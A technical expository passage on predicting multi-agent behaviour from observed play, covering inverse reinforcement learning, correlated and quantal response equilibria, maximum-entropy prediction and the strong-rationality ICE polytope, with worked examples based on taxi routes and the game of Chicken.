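# Predicting agents in new multi-agent settings with regret and maximum entropy

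## Why is it harder to predict several agents than one?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward, a number that the agent tries to make large, and the agent searches for behaviour that does so. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent's behaviour and searches for the reward, to work out what the agent wants. The same task arises when several agents affect one another, such as drivers on shared roads or hotel chains in one market. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) call this version the inverse equilibrium problem in *Computational Rationalization*, which extends a method for it that they first published in 2011. The method assumes that agents prefer to keep their regret low, where regret is the most that any of them could gain on average by acting differently while the others carry on as before. Among the behaviours that fit this assumption, it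 predicts the one with the most entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread one.

The practical aim is to predict how agents will behave in a new situation. For example, a city that plans to close a bridge wants to know where the traffic will go, but it has only observed traffic with the bridge open.

### One agent

Take a taxi driver choosing a route. The usual model describes each route by its reward features, which are measurable properties such as minutes of driving or litres of fuel, and treats the reward as their weighted sum:

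$$\text{reward}(\text{route}) = w_1 \cdot \text{time} + w_2 \cdot \text{fuel} + \dots$$

The observer can measure the features. The reward weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, which say how much each feature counts for the driver, are unknown. (Here they are presumably negative, since drivers dislike both delay and fuel bills.)

The weights still apply in a town where the driver has never been, whereas a record of the driver's turns is useless there. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and argued that a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than the behaviour itself. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites driving as a success of this approach, because engineers have learned cost functions from expert drivers and used them to steer self-driving cars in surroundings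 new to the cars.

In an early large test, reported in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 cab drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. For a model that always picked the fastest route, the average was 72%. This suggests that the model's weights on these counts captured something about drivers beyond a wish to arrive quickly, though the gain was not huge.

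More than one set of weights can explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, all routes earn the same reward, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the weights also leaves the optimal choices unchanged. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and tried to remove it by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour earns much more than the alternatives.

That remedy works only if some sensible reward makes the behaviour optimal, and there may be no such reward for imperfect agents. Suppose travel time is the only feature, and a driver usually takes the ten-minute road but sometimes takes the twelve-minute one. A negative weight on time makes only the faster road optimal, and a positive weight makes only the slower one optimal. Both are optimal only if the weight is zero, which doesn't explain why the driver usually takes the faster road.

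In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that an observer can imitate the driver without working out the weights, by matching the average time and fuel use of the driver's routes. Because reward is a weighted sum of time and fuel use, predicted routes with the same averages as the observed ones earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many different mixtures of routes have the same averages, though, so Ziebart and Maas's team used maximum entropy to choose among them.

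### Adding a second driver

Formally, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a reward for each player for every combination of actions. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) uses a version in which the drivers crash and get 0 each if both stay. If only one stays, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each.

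To turn this into an inverse problem, split each payoff into two features, safety and ground gained:

| What happens to the driver | Safety | Ground | Reward with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes (both stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes first (stays, the other swerves) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives way (swerves, the other stays) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both swerve | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The true weights are (1, 1), so the reward is safety plus ground. The observer knows the features of every outcome but not the weights.

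Suppose the observer applies the single-agent method to two drivers, Ann and Bob, where Ann always stays and Bob always swerves. Looking at Bob alone, the observer concludes that he likes swerving and predicts that he will swerve when he meets a new driver. But if the new driver also tends to swerve, Bob does better by staying, which gets him 4 instead of 3. Bob swerved because Ann stayed, and the learned reward mistakenly represents his response to her as a preference for swerving. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns more generally that, when a model of travel leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb constraints, beliefs or equilibrium conditions.

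A more careful observer might treat Ann's habit as a fixed part of Bob's surroundings. This works as long as Ann keeps the habit. But if the game changes so that a crash does more harm, for example, Ann may change what she does too, because each one's best action depends on the other's. Waugh and his co-authors reject the single-agent methods for this reason. Those methods fit one reward to one agent and cannot represent competitive or cooperative motives.

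### Joint strategies and regret

We therefore have to predict what the drivers do together. A joint strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of their actions. The drivers need not choose independently. For example, a traffic light can pick a combination at random and show each driver only their own action.

A deviation is a rule by which one agent replaces some of its actions with others while the other agents act as before. Two examples are "whenever you would have swerved, stay" and "always stay, whatever the signal". The gain from a deviation is the change in the agent's reward at each combination of actions, averaged over the joint strategy. The regret of the joint strategy is the largest gain that any agent can get from any deviation.

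In one joint strategy, both drivers swerve half of the time. The first driver stays and the second swerves a quarter of the time, and the reverse happens in the remaining quarter, so they never crash. The calculation below is for the first driver.

- Staying whenever the strategy says swerve turns giving way into a crash (from 1 to 0) with probability 1/4, and turns a double swerve into going first (from 3 to 4) with probability 1/2. The average gain is $\tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac12(+1) = \tfrac14$.
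- Swerving whenever the strategy says stay turns going first into a double swerve (from 4 to 3) with probability 1/4. The average gain is $-\tfrac14$.

Making both replacements at once gains $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$. The game and the strategy are symmetric, so the other driver's numbers are the same, and the regret is 1/4.

The same calculation works on features. Staying instead of swerving changes the average (safety, ground) by $\tfrac14(-1, 0) + \tfrac12(0, 1) = (-\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$, which with weights (1, 1) is again a gain of 1/4. With weights (2, 1) the gain is $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$, and no other deviation does better, so the regret is 0. Drivers who value safety and ground equally and make mistakes can therefore behave exactly like flawless drivers who value safety twice as much. With zero weights, every joint strategy has a regret of 0. The ambiguity of the single-agent case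 thus also arises in games, and *DIML* (2026) describes it as a central theme of research on inferring several agents' rewards. Waugh and colleagues respond with strong rationality, which constrains regret under all possible weights at once.

An agent with ten actions has ten billion possible deviations, since a deviation can map each action to any of the ten, and checking them all is impractical. Only 90 of them replace just one action with another. Waugh and colleagues prove that if none of these 90 gains the agent more than ε, then no deviation gains it more than ε times the number of actions, so checking the 90 is nearly enough.

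### Equilibrium, and why it does not settle the prediction

With one agent, an observer who knew the true weights could predict the agent's action by computing the best one, apart from ties and mistakes. In a game, the observer also needs some account of how the players' choices fit together. The classic account is Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses independently, possibly at random, and none can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver always stays and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver tosses a coin, and staying and swerving both earn 2 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change.

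The definition doesn't determine which of the three will happen. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raised a deeper doubt. A player has reason to play its part only if it believes the other player will too, but that belief is justified only by the other player's belief about the first, so the reasoning is circular. He called the argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

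Aumann preferred correlated equilibrium, a joint strategy in which a signal can coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deviating. In the terms above, its regret is zero. A traffic light is the standard example. Green means stay, red means swerve, and the light gives green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. A driver on green gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying, while a driver on red gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, producing a pattern that independent coin tosses could not.

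Signals can also make both players better off. If the signal picks one of the three crash-free outcomes, each with probability 1/3, a driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to stay or swerve. That driver expects 2 from either action and has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages 8/3, about 2.67, whereas no mixture of the three Nash equilibria can give both drivers more than 2.5. Aumann made this point using a Chicken game with different payoffs.

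His main theorem matters more to an outside observer. If every player maximises expected reward given what it knows, and all of them start from the same prior probabilities, then the observer sees a correlated equilibrium. The shared prior is a strong assumption, but Waugh and colleagues point to simple learning rules that also lead repeated play to correlated equilibrium. Each player can follow these rules alone, without an outside signal such as a traffic light.

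The definition of correlated equilibrium is so general that Chicken has infinitely many. The traffic light, the three-way signal and the coin tosses are all examples, and so is every mixture of them. Even an observer who knows the rewards perfectly and assumes the players are perfectly rational cannot narrow them down to a single prediction.

### Players who make mistakes

Real players are not perfectly rational. In the centipede game, two people pass a growing sum of money back and forth until one takes it. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes it immediately, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) report in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that fewer than 10% of first movers do so in laboratory experiments.

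McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built mistakes into the theory. In their model a player chooses better actions more often, but not always. The usual version is the logit formula, in which $U(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ given how the others act:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U(b)}}$$

λ is the rationality parameter, and its inverse is the temperature. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. For any λ above 0, the player chooses an action less often the further its average payoff falls below the best one. If a driver in Chicken expects the other to stay a quarter of the time, staying has an average payoff of 3 and swerving 2.5. The driver then stays 62% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99% with λ = 10.

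The other driver is making the same kind of calculation, so this is not yet an equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, the formula gives each player's probabilities when applied to the other players' actual probabilities. In this Chicken game, both drivers staying half the time is an equilibrium at every λ. When λ is above 2, there are also two lopsided equilibria. At λ = 4, one driver in each of these stays about 98% of the time and the other about 2%. So allowing for mistakes does not guarantee a single prediction either.

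It also adds an unknown, λ, which multiplies the reward in the formula. Doubling all the reward weights and halving λ therefore leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits the formula to the choices of language models, reports a version of λ adjusted for the size of the payoffs. The economists Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raised a more serious objection in 2008, that quantal response in its most general form can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues accept this but reply that such a fit requires unusual errors, either larger for some actions than for others or linked between actions, and that the model does make real predictions under the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed errors.

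Quantal response also assumes that players err independently, so it can't represent players who coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, try to model both errors and coordination. For each action, they limit how much a player can gain by disobeying the signal, then choose the joint strategy with the greatest entropy within those limits. With known payoffs, their model fitted human play in twelve laboratory games better than the logit formula did, but the logit formula fitted better on human–AI data constructed so that the two sides chose independently. The human result is less striking than it sounds because the twelve games have two players with two actions each. A joint strategy in such a game has only three free numbers, and the model has four limits to tune.

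### Scoring a prediction

Since all these predictions are probabilities, comparing them takes a score that works on probabilities. The usual one is log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened. If $\tilde P$ is how often each outcome occurred and $P$ is the prediction, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_a \tilde P(a) \log P(a),$$

and lower is better. Ziebart and Maas's team scored their taxi model in this way too: it had a log loss of 6.85 on the drivers' routes, against 7.91 for a rival that treated each turn as a separate choice.

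The polite drivers from earlier both swerve half of the time and otherwise take turns going first. With logarithms to base 2, predicting their exact frequencies gives a log loss of 1.5, the lowest possible. Predicting the three-way signal, with 1/3 on each crash-free outcome, gives 1.58. Predicting coin tosses, with 1/4 on every outcome including the crash, gives 2. The three-way signal is the better of these two guesses only if the drivers never crash. After a single crash its log loss becomes infinite, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero, while the coin-toss prediction still has a log loss of 2.

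## Why choose the prediction with the most entropy?

The log loss of a prediction depends on what the agents really do, which the observer doesn't know in advance. The observer may still be able to narrow the possibilities down to a set, such as every distribution of routes with a certain average travel time, or every correlated equilibrium of a game. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a rule for choosing one distribution from such a set. It picks the distribution with the greatest entropy:

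$$H(P) = -\sum_a P(a) \log P(a)$$

This is the formula for log loss when the prediction equals the true frequencies. Entropy is therefore the loss that remains even for an observer who knows the frequencies exactly. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. In Chicken, the coin tosses have an entropy of 2 bits, the three-way signal 1.58 and the traffic light 1. If Ann always stays and Bob always swerves, the entropy is 0.

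Suppose a driver can choose between roads that take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and the observer knows only that the driver's trips average 11 minutes. Many distributions fit, including these three:

| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 1.30 |

The first distribution rules out the slowest road and the second rules out the middle one, but an average of 11 minutes isn't evidence for ruling out either road. The third has the most entropy of all the distributions that fit that average. Jaynes argued for choosing it because any other choice would add information that the observer doesn't have.

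### A guarantee about the worst case

Not everyone finds that argument convincing. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, offer a different reason, which comes from log loss itself. Imagine that the observer announces a prediction $Q$, and an adversary then picks the true distribution $P$ from a set $\Gamma$ so as to make the loss as large as possible. If $\Gamma$ is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member), then

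$$\min_Q \max_{P \in \Gamma} \Big( -\sum_a P(a) \log Q(a) \Big) = H(P^*),$$

where $P^*$ is the member of $\Gamma$ with the greatest entropy. The only prediction that achieves this minimum is $P^*$ itself. The observer was free to announce a prediction outside $\Gamma$, but gains nothing by doing so. Grünwald and Dawid credit this result to Topsøe, who published it in 1979, and extend it to other ways of scoring predictions.

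The first half of the proof is that no prediction can guarantee a loss below $H(P^*)$. The adversary can always choose $P^*$ as the truth, and the best prediction is then $P^*$ itself, which has an expected loss of $H(P^*)$.

Second, the average loss from $P^*$ is never more than $H(P^*)$. This is easiest to see when the observer knows an average, as in the three-road example. There the loss from $P^*$ is 0.70 bits on the fastest road, 1.90 on the middle one and 3.11 on the slowest, so each extra minute adds 0.60 bits. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average travel time, and it is 1.30 bits for every distribution that averages 11 minutes, including the other two in the table.

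Equilibrium conditions are inequalities, so the loss may differ from one member of the set to another, but it still can't exceed $H(P^*)$. Suppose the loss were larger than that for some $P$ in $\Gamma$. Mixing a tiny share ε of $P$ into $P^*$ would give a distribution that is still in $\Gamma$, because $\Gamma$ is convex, and its entropy would exceed that of $P^*$ by roughly ε times the excess loss. This is impossible, because $P^*$ has the most entropy in $\Gamma$. It also follows that $P^*$ gives positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under any member of $\Gamma$, since otherwise the loss for that member would be infinite.

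All this assumes that the true distribution is in $\Gamma$. If the observer saw too few trips and the driver's real average is 12 minutes, the maximum-entropy prediction for 11 minutes loses 1.90 bits. Giving each road a probability of 1/3 would have lost only 1.58 bits, so the observer would have done better to ignore the data. The same condition applies to MaxEnt ICE, because Waugh and colleagues invoke this theorem for it using a set built from observed behaviour.

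### Learning one agent's weights

For a single agent, the principle leads directly to a way of learning reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues used it in their taxi study to choose among the many mixtures of routes that match a driver's average features. Write $f(r)$ for the list of features of route $r$, and $\tilde f$ for the observed averages. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ subject to

$$\sum_r P(r)\, f(r) = \tilde f.$$

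The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here one number $w_k$ per feature, and look for the point where the derivative is zero. That gives $\log P(r) = w \cdot f(r) + \text{constant}$, or

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(r)}}{\sum_s e^{w \cdot f(s)}}.$$

The sum $w \cdot f(r)$ has the same form as the reward in the previous section, so the multipliers serve as reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability grows exponentially with the reward. This is also the logit formula with λ = 1, although the derivation does not assume that drivers make mistakes. In the three-road example, the weight on time is −0.42 per minute, so a road that takes two minutes longer than another is 2.3 times less likely.

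Setting every weight to zero no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts that the driver takes every route equally often. Doubling the weights also changes the prediction. The method therefore removes both ambiguities that Ng and Russell described, provided that no feature duplicates the others. But it fixes the rationality parameter at 1, so the size of the weights reflects both how much the driver cares and how consistently the driver chooses.

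To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability that the formula gives to the observed routes. The gradient, which shows how to change the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, is

$$\tilde f - \sum_r P(r)\, f(r),$$

the observed averages minus the expected ones. With the three roads and a weight of zero, the expected time is 12 minutes and the observed time is 11. The gradient is −1, so the weight has to fall. At −0.3 the expected time is 11.24 minutes, and at −0.42 it is 11 and the gradient is zero. There is only one peak, so this kind of climbing can't get stuck on a lower one. At the peak the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about average reward holds.

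The sum over routes is hard to compute directly because the Pittsburgh network had over 300,000 road segments and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm avoids listing every route by working backwards from the destination. For each segment, it adds up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways to finish the trip, and the relative sizes of these sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each segment, which gives the expected features. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues also saved time by considering only reasonably good routes.

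Spreading probability over whole routes gives different predictions from spreading it over turns. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that treats every turn as a separate choice gives the first route 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, and it may give the same routes different probabilities on the return trip. The rival model in the taxi study had this flaw, which probably contributed to its higher log loss.

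The observed averages come from limited samples, so they are slightly wrong. The usual remedy is to let the predicted averages differ slightly from them, which is equivalent to penalizing large weights. When an action's outcome is partly random, the formula is only an approximation. Later work therefore replaces ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty about actions given what the agents have seen so far.

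### Games with known payoffs

An observer may know a game's payoffs and believe that the players are in some correlated equilibrium, without knowing which one. The condition that no player can gain by deviating is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. This linearity also makes a correlated equilibrium easy to compute when the full payoff table is available, as *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) explains, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players.

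The worst-case guarantee applies because the set is convex. It doesn't apply to the set of Nash equilibria, which isn't always convex. In Chicken, "Ann always goes first" and "Bob always goes first" are both Nash equilibria, but an equal mixture of them (the traffic light) isn't, because the drivers' actions depend on each other.

Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, proposed choosing the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy. It has the form

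$$P^*(a) \propto \exp\Big( -\sum_i \sum_{b \neq a_i} \mu_i(a_i \to b)\; g_i(b, a) \Big),$$

where $g_i(b, a)$ is what player $i$ would gain by playing $b$ instead of $a_i$ while the others play their part of $a$. The multipliers $\mu$ are never negative, so a possible gain from deviating makes an outcome less likely, and a possible loss makes it more likely. A multiplier measures how fast the entropy would rise if the observer allowed that deviation a small positive gain. It is zero if the player strictly prefers not to deviate.

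The original Chicken payoffs are a poor illustration because their multipliers are all zero. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, use a more dangerous version, in which two cars meet at a crossing. Each driver gets −99 if both go and 0 if both stop. If only one goes, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 0. Coin tosses are not an equilibrium here, because a driver told to go would face an even chance of a crash and would rather stop.

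In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, a crash has a probability of about 1 in 300, and each of the other three outcomes has a probability close to 1/3. The multiplier on replacing "go" with "stop" is about 0.023 for each driver, and the multiplier on replacing "stop" with "go" is zero. In a crash, each driver would have gained 99 by stopping, so the formula makes a crash $e^{2 \times 0.023 \times 99}$, or nearly 100, times less likely than both drivers stopping. The entropy is 1.61 bits. An observer who knows nothing about the payoffs can guarantee only 2 bits, so assuming equilibrium is informative in this game.

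The formula is also compact. A game with ten players and ten actions each has ten billion outcomes but only 900 multipliers. To find the multipliers, Ortiz and colleagues start with arbitrary values. They raise a multiplier if the player would gain from the corresponding deviation under the current joint strategy, and lower it (though never below zero) if the player would lose. They prove that this procedure converges to the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

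One exception is a game in which every equilibrium gives some outcome zero probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each prisoner does better by confessing, no matter what the other does, so both always confess in the only correlated equilibrium. An exponential is never zero, so the formula can approach this equilibrium but not reach it. Ortiz and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing each player a tiny gain from deviating.

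The maximum entropy equilibrium was also proposed for players who want to hide their intentions. If the other players' behavior stays fixed, a player can't become harder to predict from their actions by changing how its own actions depend on theirs, unless the change breaks the equilibrium. The entropy of a joint strategy is the entropy of the others' actions plus the entropy of the player's action given theirs. If the second part could rise while the first stayed the same, the total would rise too, but it is already the highest of any equilibrium.

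### Four equilibria of Chicken

With the original Chicken payoffs, a joint strategy is a correlated equilibrium exactly when neither a crash nor a double swerve is more likely than either of the outcomes in which one driver goes first. The coin tosses just satisfy this condition because they make all four outcomes equally likely. No distribution over four outcomes has more entropy, so this is the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

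Ziebart and colleagues compare the maximum entropy equilibrium with three other equilibria in their paper on Markov games. The table gives the log loss in bits for each combination of prediction and truth.

| Prediction | Truth: Ann goes first | Truth: Bob goes first | Truth: three-way signal | Truth: coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes first | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Bob goes first | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
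| Three-way signal | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | ∞ |
| Coin tosses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the first three predictions rules out something that happens in another equilibrium, while the coin tosses rule out nothing.

Ziebart and colleagues also describe this in terms of gambling. Suppose a bookmaker pays four times the stake on whichever outcome occurs. A gambler who spreads their money evenly over all four outcomes always ends up with the amount they started with. One who trusts the three-way signal and bets a third of their money on each crash-free outcome gains a third every round until the first crash, when they lose everything.

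They add that the coin tosses are the only equilibrium in which a crash is possible. This is true of the four equilibria in the table but not in general. For example, there is another equilibrium in which a crash and the two outcomes where one driver goes first each have a probability of 1/3. It is the only one of the polytope's five corners missing from the table. In the more dangerous game, Brandenburg and colleagues also find five corners, two of which allow a crash.

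Other predictions can also avoid infinite loss. One example gives probability 3/8 to each outcome in which one driver goes first and 1/8 to each of the other two. Its loss is 1.42 bits if the same driver always goes first, and 1.94 bits if the three-way signal or the missing fifth corner describes what the drivers do. It does worse than the coin-toss prediction only when the drivers' behavior is close to the coin tosses themselves, where its loss is 2.21 bits. The maximum-entropy prediction has the best worst case, but an observer with any reason to expect the drivers to take turns would do better with the other prediction.

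An observer could guarantee the same 2 bits without knowing the payoffs, so assuming that the drivers are in equilibrium doesn't improve the guarantee in this game.

### Do agents maximise entropy?

Ann and Bob have no obvious reason to toss coins, since both would do better with the three-way signal. Ortiz and colleagues hoped that maximum entropy might describe where simple learning rules lead players, but their preliminary experiments did not support this. When players followed rules that keep regret low, their play did not seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium, let alone the one with the greatest entropy.

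The usual reply is that entropy describes the observer's ignorance, so the players need not care about it. Wolpert (2005), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, argues that a prediction of play combines the randomness in the players' choices with what the observer doesn't know about them. Suppose the observer knows that one driver always goes first but not which one. The sensible prediction is 50% for each, even though in any actual pair the same driver goes first every time. Wolpert points out that even when the observer is certain that every player is perfectly rational, such a prediction can look irrational, because no player responds optimally to the predicted behaviour of the others.

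The logit formula can be read the same way. In Wolpert's *Information Theory*, an observer has to guess one player's strategy, knowing that player's average payoff and how the other players act. The logit formula gives the guess with the most entropy consistent with this information. Although McKelvey and Palfrey used the formula to describe players who make mistakes, it can equally describe an observer's limited information about players who don't make any.

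This reply seems right, but it means that the quality of the prediction depends on how well the constraints capture what the observer knows. If drivers in a town are known to take turns, the observer has to include that in the constraints, because the principle can't supply it. The worst-case argument isn't decisive either. Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and warn that minimax rules have problems of their own. They also note that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities as evidence arrives.

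A more practical difficulty is that the prediction depends on how the observer lists the actions. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, consider a player with two actions, A and B. With no other constraints, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. But if the list contains $b$ identical copies of B, the copies together get $b/(1+b)$, which is 2/3 for two copies and 9/10 for nine.

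Equilibrium conditions don't remove the problem. Suppose the observer of Chicken lists "swerve" twice for each driver, once with the horn and once without, and the horn doesn't affect the payoffs. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the probability of a crash then drops from 25% to about 12%, though the drivers haven't changed. Liu and colleagues propose a modified measure, affinity entropy, that treats identical actions as one. For actions that are merely similar, such as two routes that share most of their roads, the observer still has to decide how similar they must be to count as the same.

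## How can regret stand in for a reward nobody knows?

An observer has to know a game's payoffs to find its maximum-entropy equilibrium. A city watching its traffic doesn't know how much drivers care about time or fuel, but it can pick any set of reward weights and compute how much regret the drivers' observed behaviour would give them under those weights. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell use these regrets as a benchmark and argue that a prediction should have no more regret than the agents' own behaviour, whatever the true weights are.

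### Preferring less regret

This assumes that agents are content with a joint strategy if, under their true weights, it has no more regret than their actual behavior. For a driver alone on the road, preferring less regret is the same as preferring a higher average reward. The driver's best deviation is to take the best route every time, so regret is that route's reward minus the driver's average reward.

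When there are several agents, behaviors with the same regret can have different rewards. In Chicken, the coin tosses and the three-way signal both have zero regret, so they count as equally good under the assumption, though any driver would presumably choose the signal, which has a higher reward. I think the assumption is better understood as one about stability, because agents with low regret have little reason to change what they do.

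*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) gives an argument for caring about this kind of stability. It considers rules that recommend a set of joint strategies for every game, and proves that correlated equilibrium is the only such rule with three properties. The rule never recommends an action that does worse than another no matter what the other players do. It treats actions with the same payoffs as interchangeable. It also satisfies the sure-thing principle, which says roughly that advice that is right in each of two situations is still right when a player doesn't know which one they are in.

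These are reasons for advising players to play a correlated equilibrium, but real players may ignore the advice. Waugh and his co-authors therefore don't require the regret to be zero. If the observed drivers make mistakes, the predicted drivers may make mistakes of a similar size.

### Searching for the weights with the least regret

An obvious way to use regret is to look for weights that give the observed behaviour little regret. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) does this for games such as competition between firms that sell in several markets. For each observation, the method adds up what every player could have gained by responding optimally to the others' actual choices. The total is convex in the weights, so a computer can minimise it without getting stuck in a poor local minimum, and it doesn't have to solve for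 an equilibrium. In a simulation with 20 firms and 7 markets, the method stayed accurate with noisy observations, while an older method based on first-order equilibrium conditions gave degenerate estimates.

The earlier ambiguities recur, however. Zero weights make the total zero, so the method has to fix the scale, for example by requiring nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Several sets of weights may still fit equally well, and Feik and colleagues note that predictions can be perfect even when the weights are wrong. They guarantee that a small total implies an accurate prediction only under a condition that rules out multiple equilibria, and Chicken doesn't satisfy it.

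Their measure also scores each outcome in hindsight. If the drivers in Chicken toss coins, both wish they had acted differently after every crash and every double swerve. Their total gain from switching averages 1, even though the coin tosses are an equilibrium and have zero regret in the sense used here, where a deviation can depend only on the driver's own action.

### Strong rationality

Waugh and his co-authors avoid choosing weights altogether. Write $v_f(P)$ for the average change in an agent's reward features when it uses deviation $f$ and the joint strategy is $P$. With weights $w$, the agent gains $w \cdot v_f(P)$, so the regret is

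$$R(P, w) = \max_f \; w \cdot v_f(P).$$

If $\tilde P$ is the observed behaviour, a prediction $P$ satisfies strong rationality when

$$R(P, w) \le R(\tilde P, w) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

This condition is sufficient for the agents to be content with the prediction, because the weights it covers include their true ones. It is also necessary if the observer knows nothing about the weights. If a prediction breaks the condition for some $w$, that $w$ could be the agents' true weights, and they would then prefer what they already do.

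Strong rationality rejects coin tosses as a prediction for the polite drivers, who never crash, because the coin tosses have more regret than the drivers when safety counts twice as much as ground. If the two count equally, the polite drivers' regret is 1/4 and the coin tosses have none. But if safety counts twice as much, the polite drivers have no regret, while a coin-tossing driver gains 1/4 on average by replacing every "stay" with "swerve".

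The ambiguities that cause problems for other methods are harmless here, because doubling the weights doubles both sides of the inequality and zero weights make both sides zero.

### From infinitely many conditions to a polytope

Strong rationality is hard to use directly because it imposes a condition for every possible $w$. The set of acceptable predictions is convex, because for any fixed $w$ the regret of a mixture is at most the same mixture of the regrets. Waugh and colleagues nonetheless describe the direct formulation as non-convex, since it multiplies unknown weights by unknown probabilities. Checking whether a given prediction belongs to the set is hard because it requires searching for weights that make $R(P, w) - R(\tilde P, w)$ positive, and a difference between two convex functions can have many separate peaks.

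*Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2010), an earlier workshop paper, first tries a cruder solution, which requires every deviation to change the features by exactly as much under the prediction as under the observed behaviour. The regret is then the same under both, whatever the weights. The constraints are linear, but small games have too many of them. With two players, ten actions each and two features, there are 360 equations for only 100 outcomes, so the prediction usually just copies the data. The paper also tries constraining only the regret, by listing the extreme weights under which each deviation is the best one, but the length of this list can grow exponentially with the number of features.

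The solution they published in 2011 is both looser than exact matching and shorter than the list. It requires that for each deviation $f$ there are numbers $\eta_{fg}$, none of them negative and summing to 1 over $g$, with

$$v_f(P) = \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, v_g(\tilde P).$$

The feature changes from any deviation under the prediction must be a mixture of the feature changes from deviations under the observed behaviour. The joint strategies that satisfy this condition form the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. Waugh and colleagues prove that it contains exactly the strongly rational predictions.

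To see why, start with the regret of the prediction, which is the largest of the gains $w \cdot v_f(P)$. The largest is below some bound exactly when every one of them is, so each deviation can be treated separately. What has to hold for deviation $f$ is that

$$w \cdot v_f(P) \le \max_g \; w \cdot v_g(\tilde P) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

If $v_f(P)$ is a mixture of the observed vectors, this holds because the gain on the left is an average of the observed gains, which can't exceed the largest of them.

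Now suppose that $v_f(P)$ is not such a mixture. With two features, the vectors are points on a plane. The mixtures of the observed points fill a polygon, and $v_f(P)$ lies outside it, so a straight line separates the two. If the weight vector is perpendicular to this line and directed away from the polygon, $f$ gains more than any observed deviation, so strong rationality fails. The same argument works with more features.

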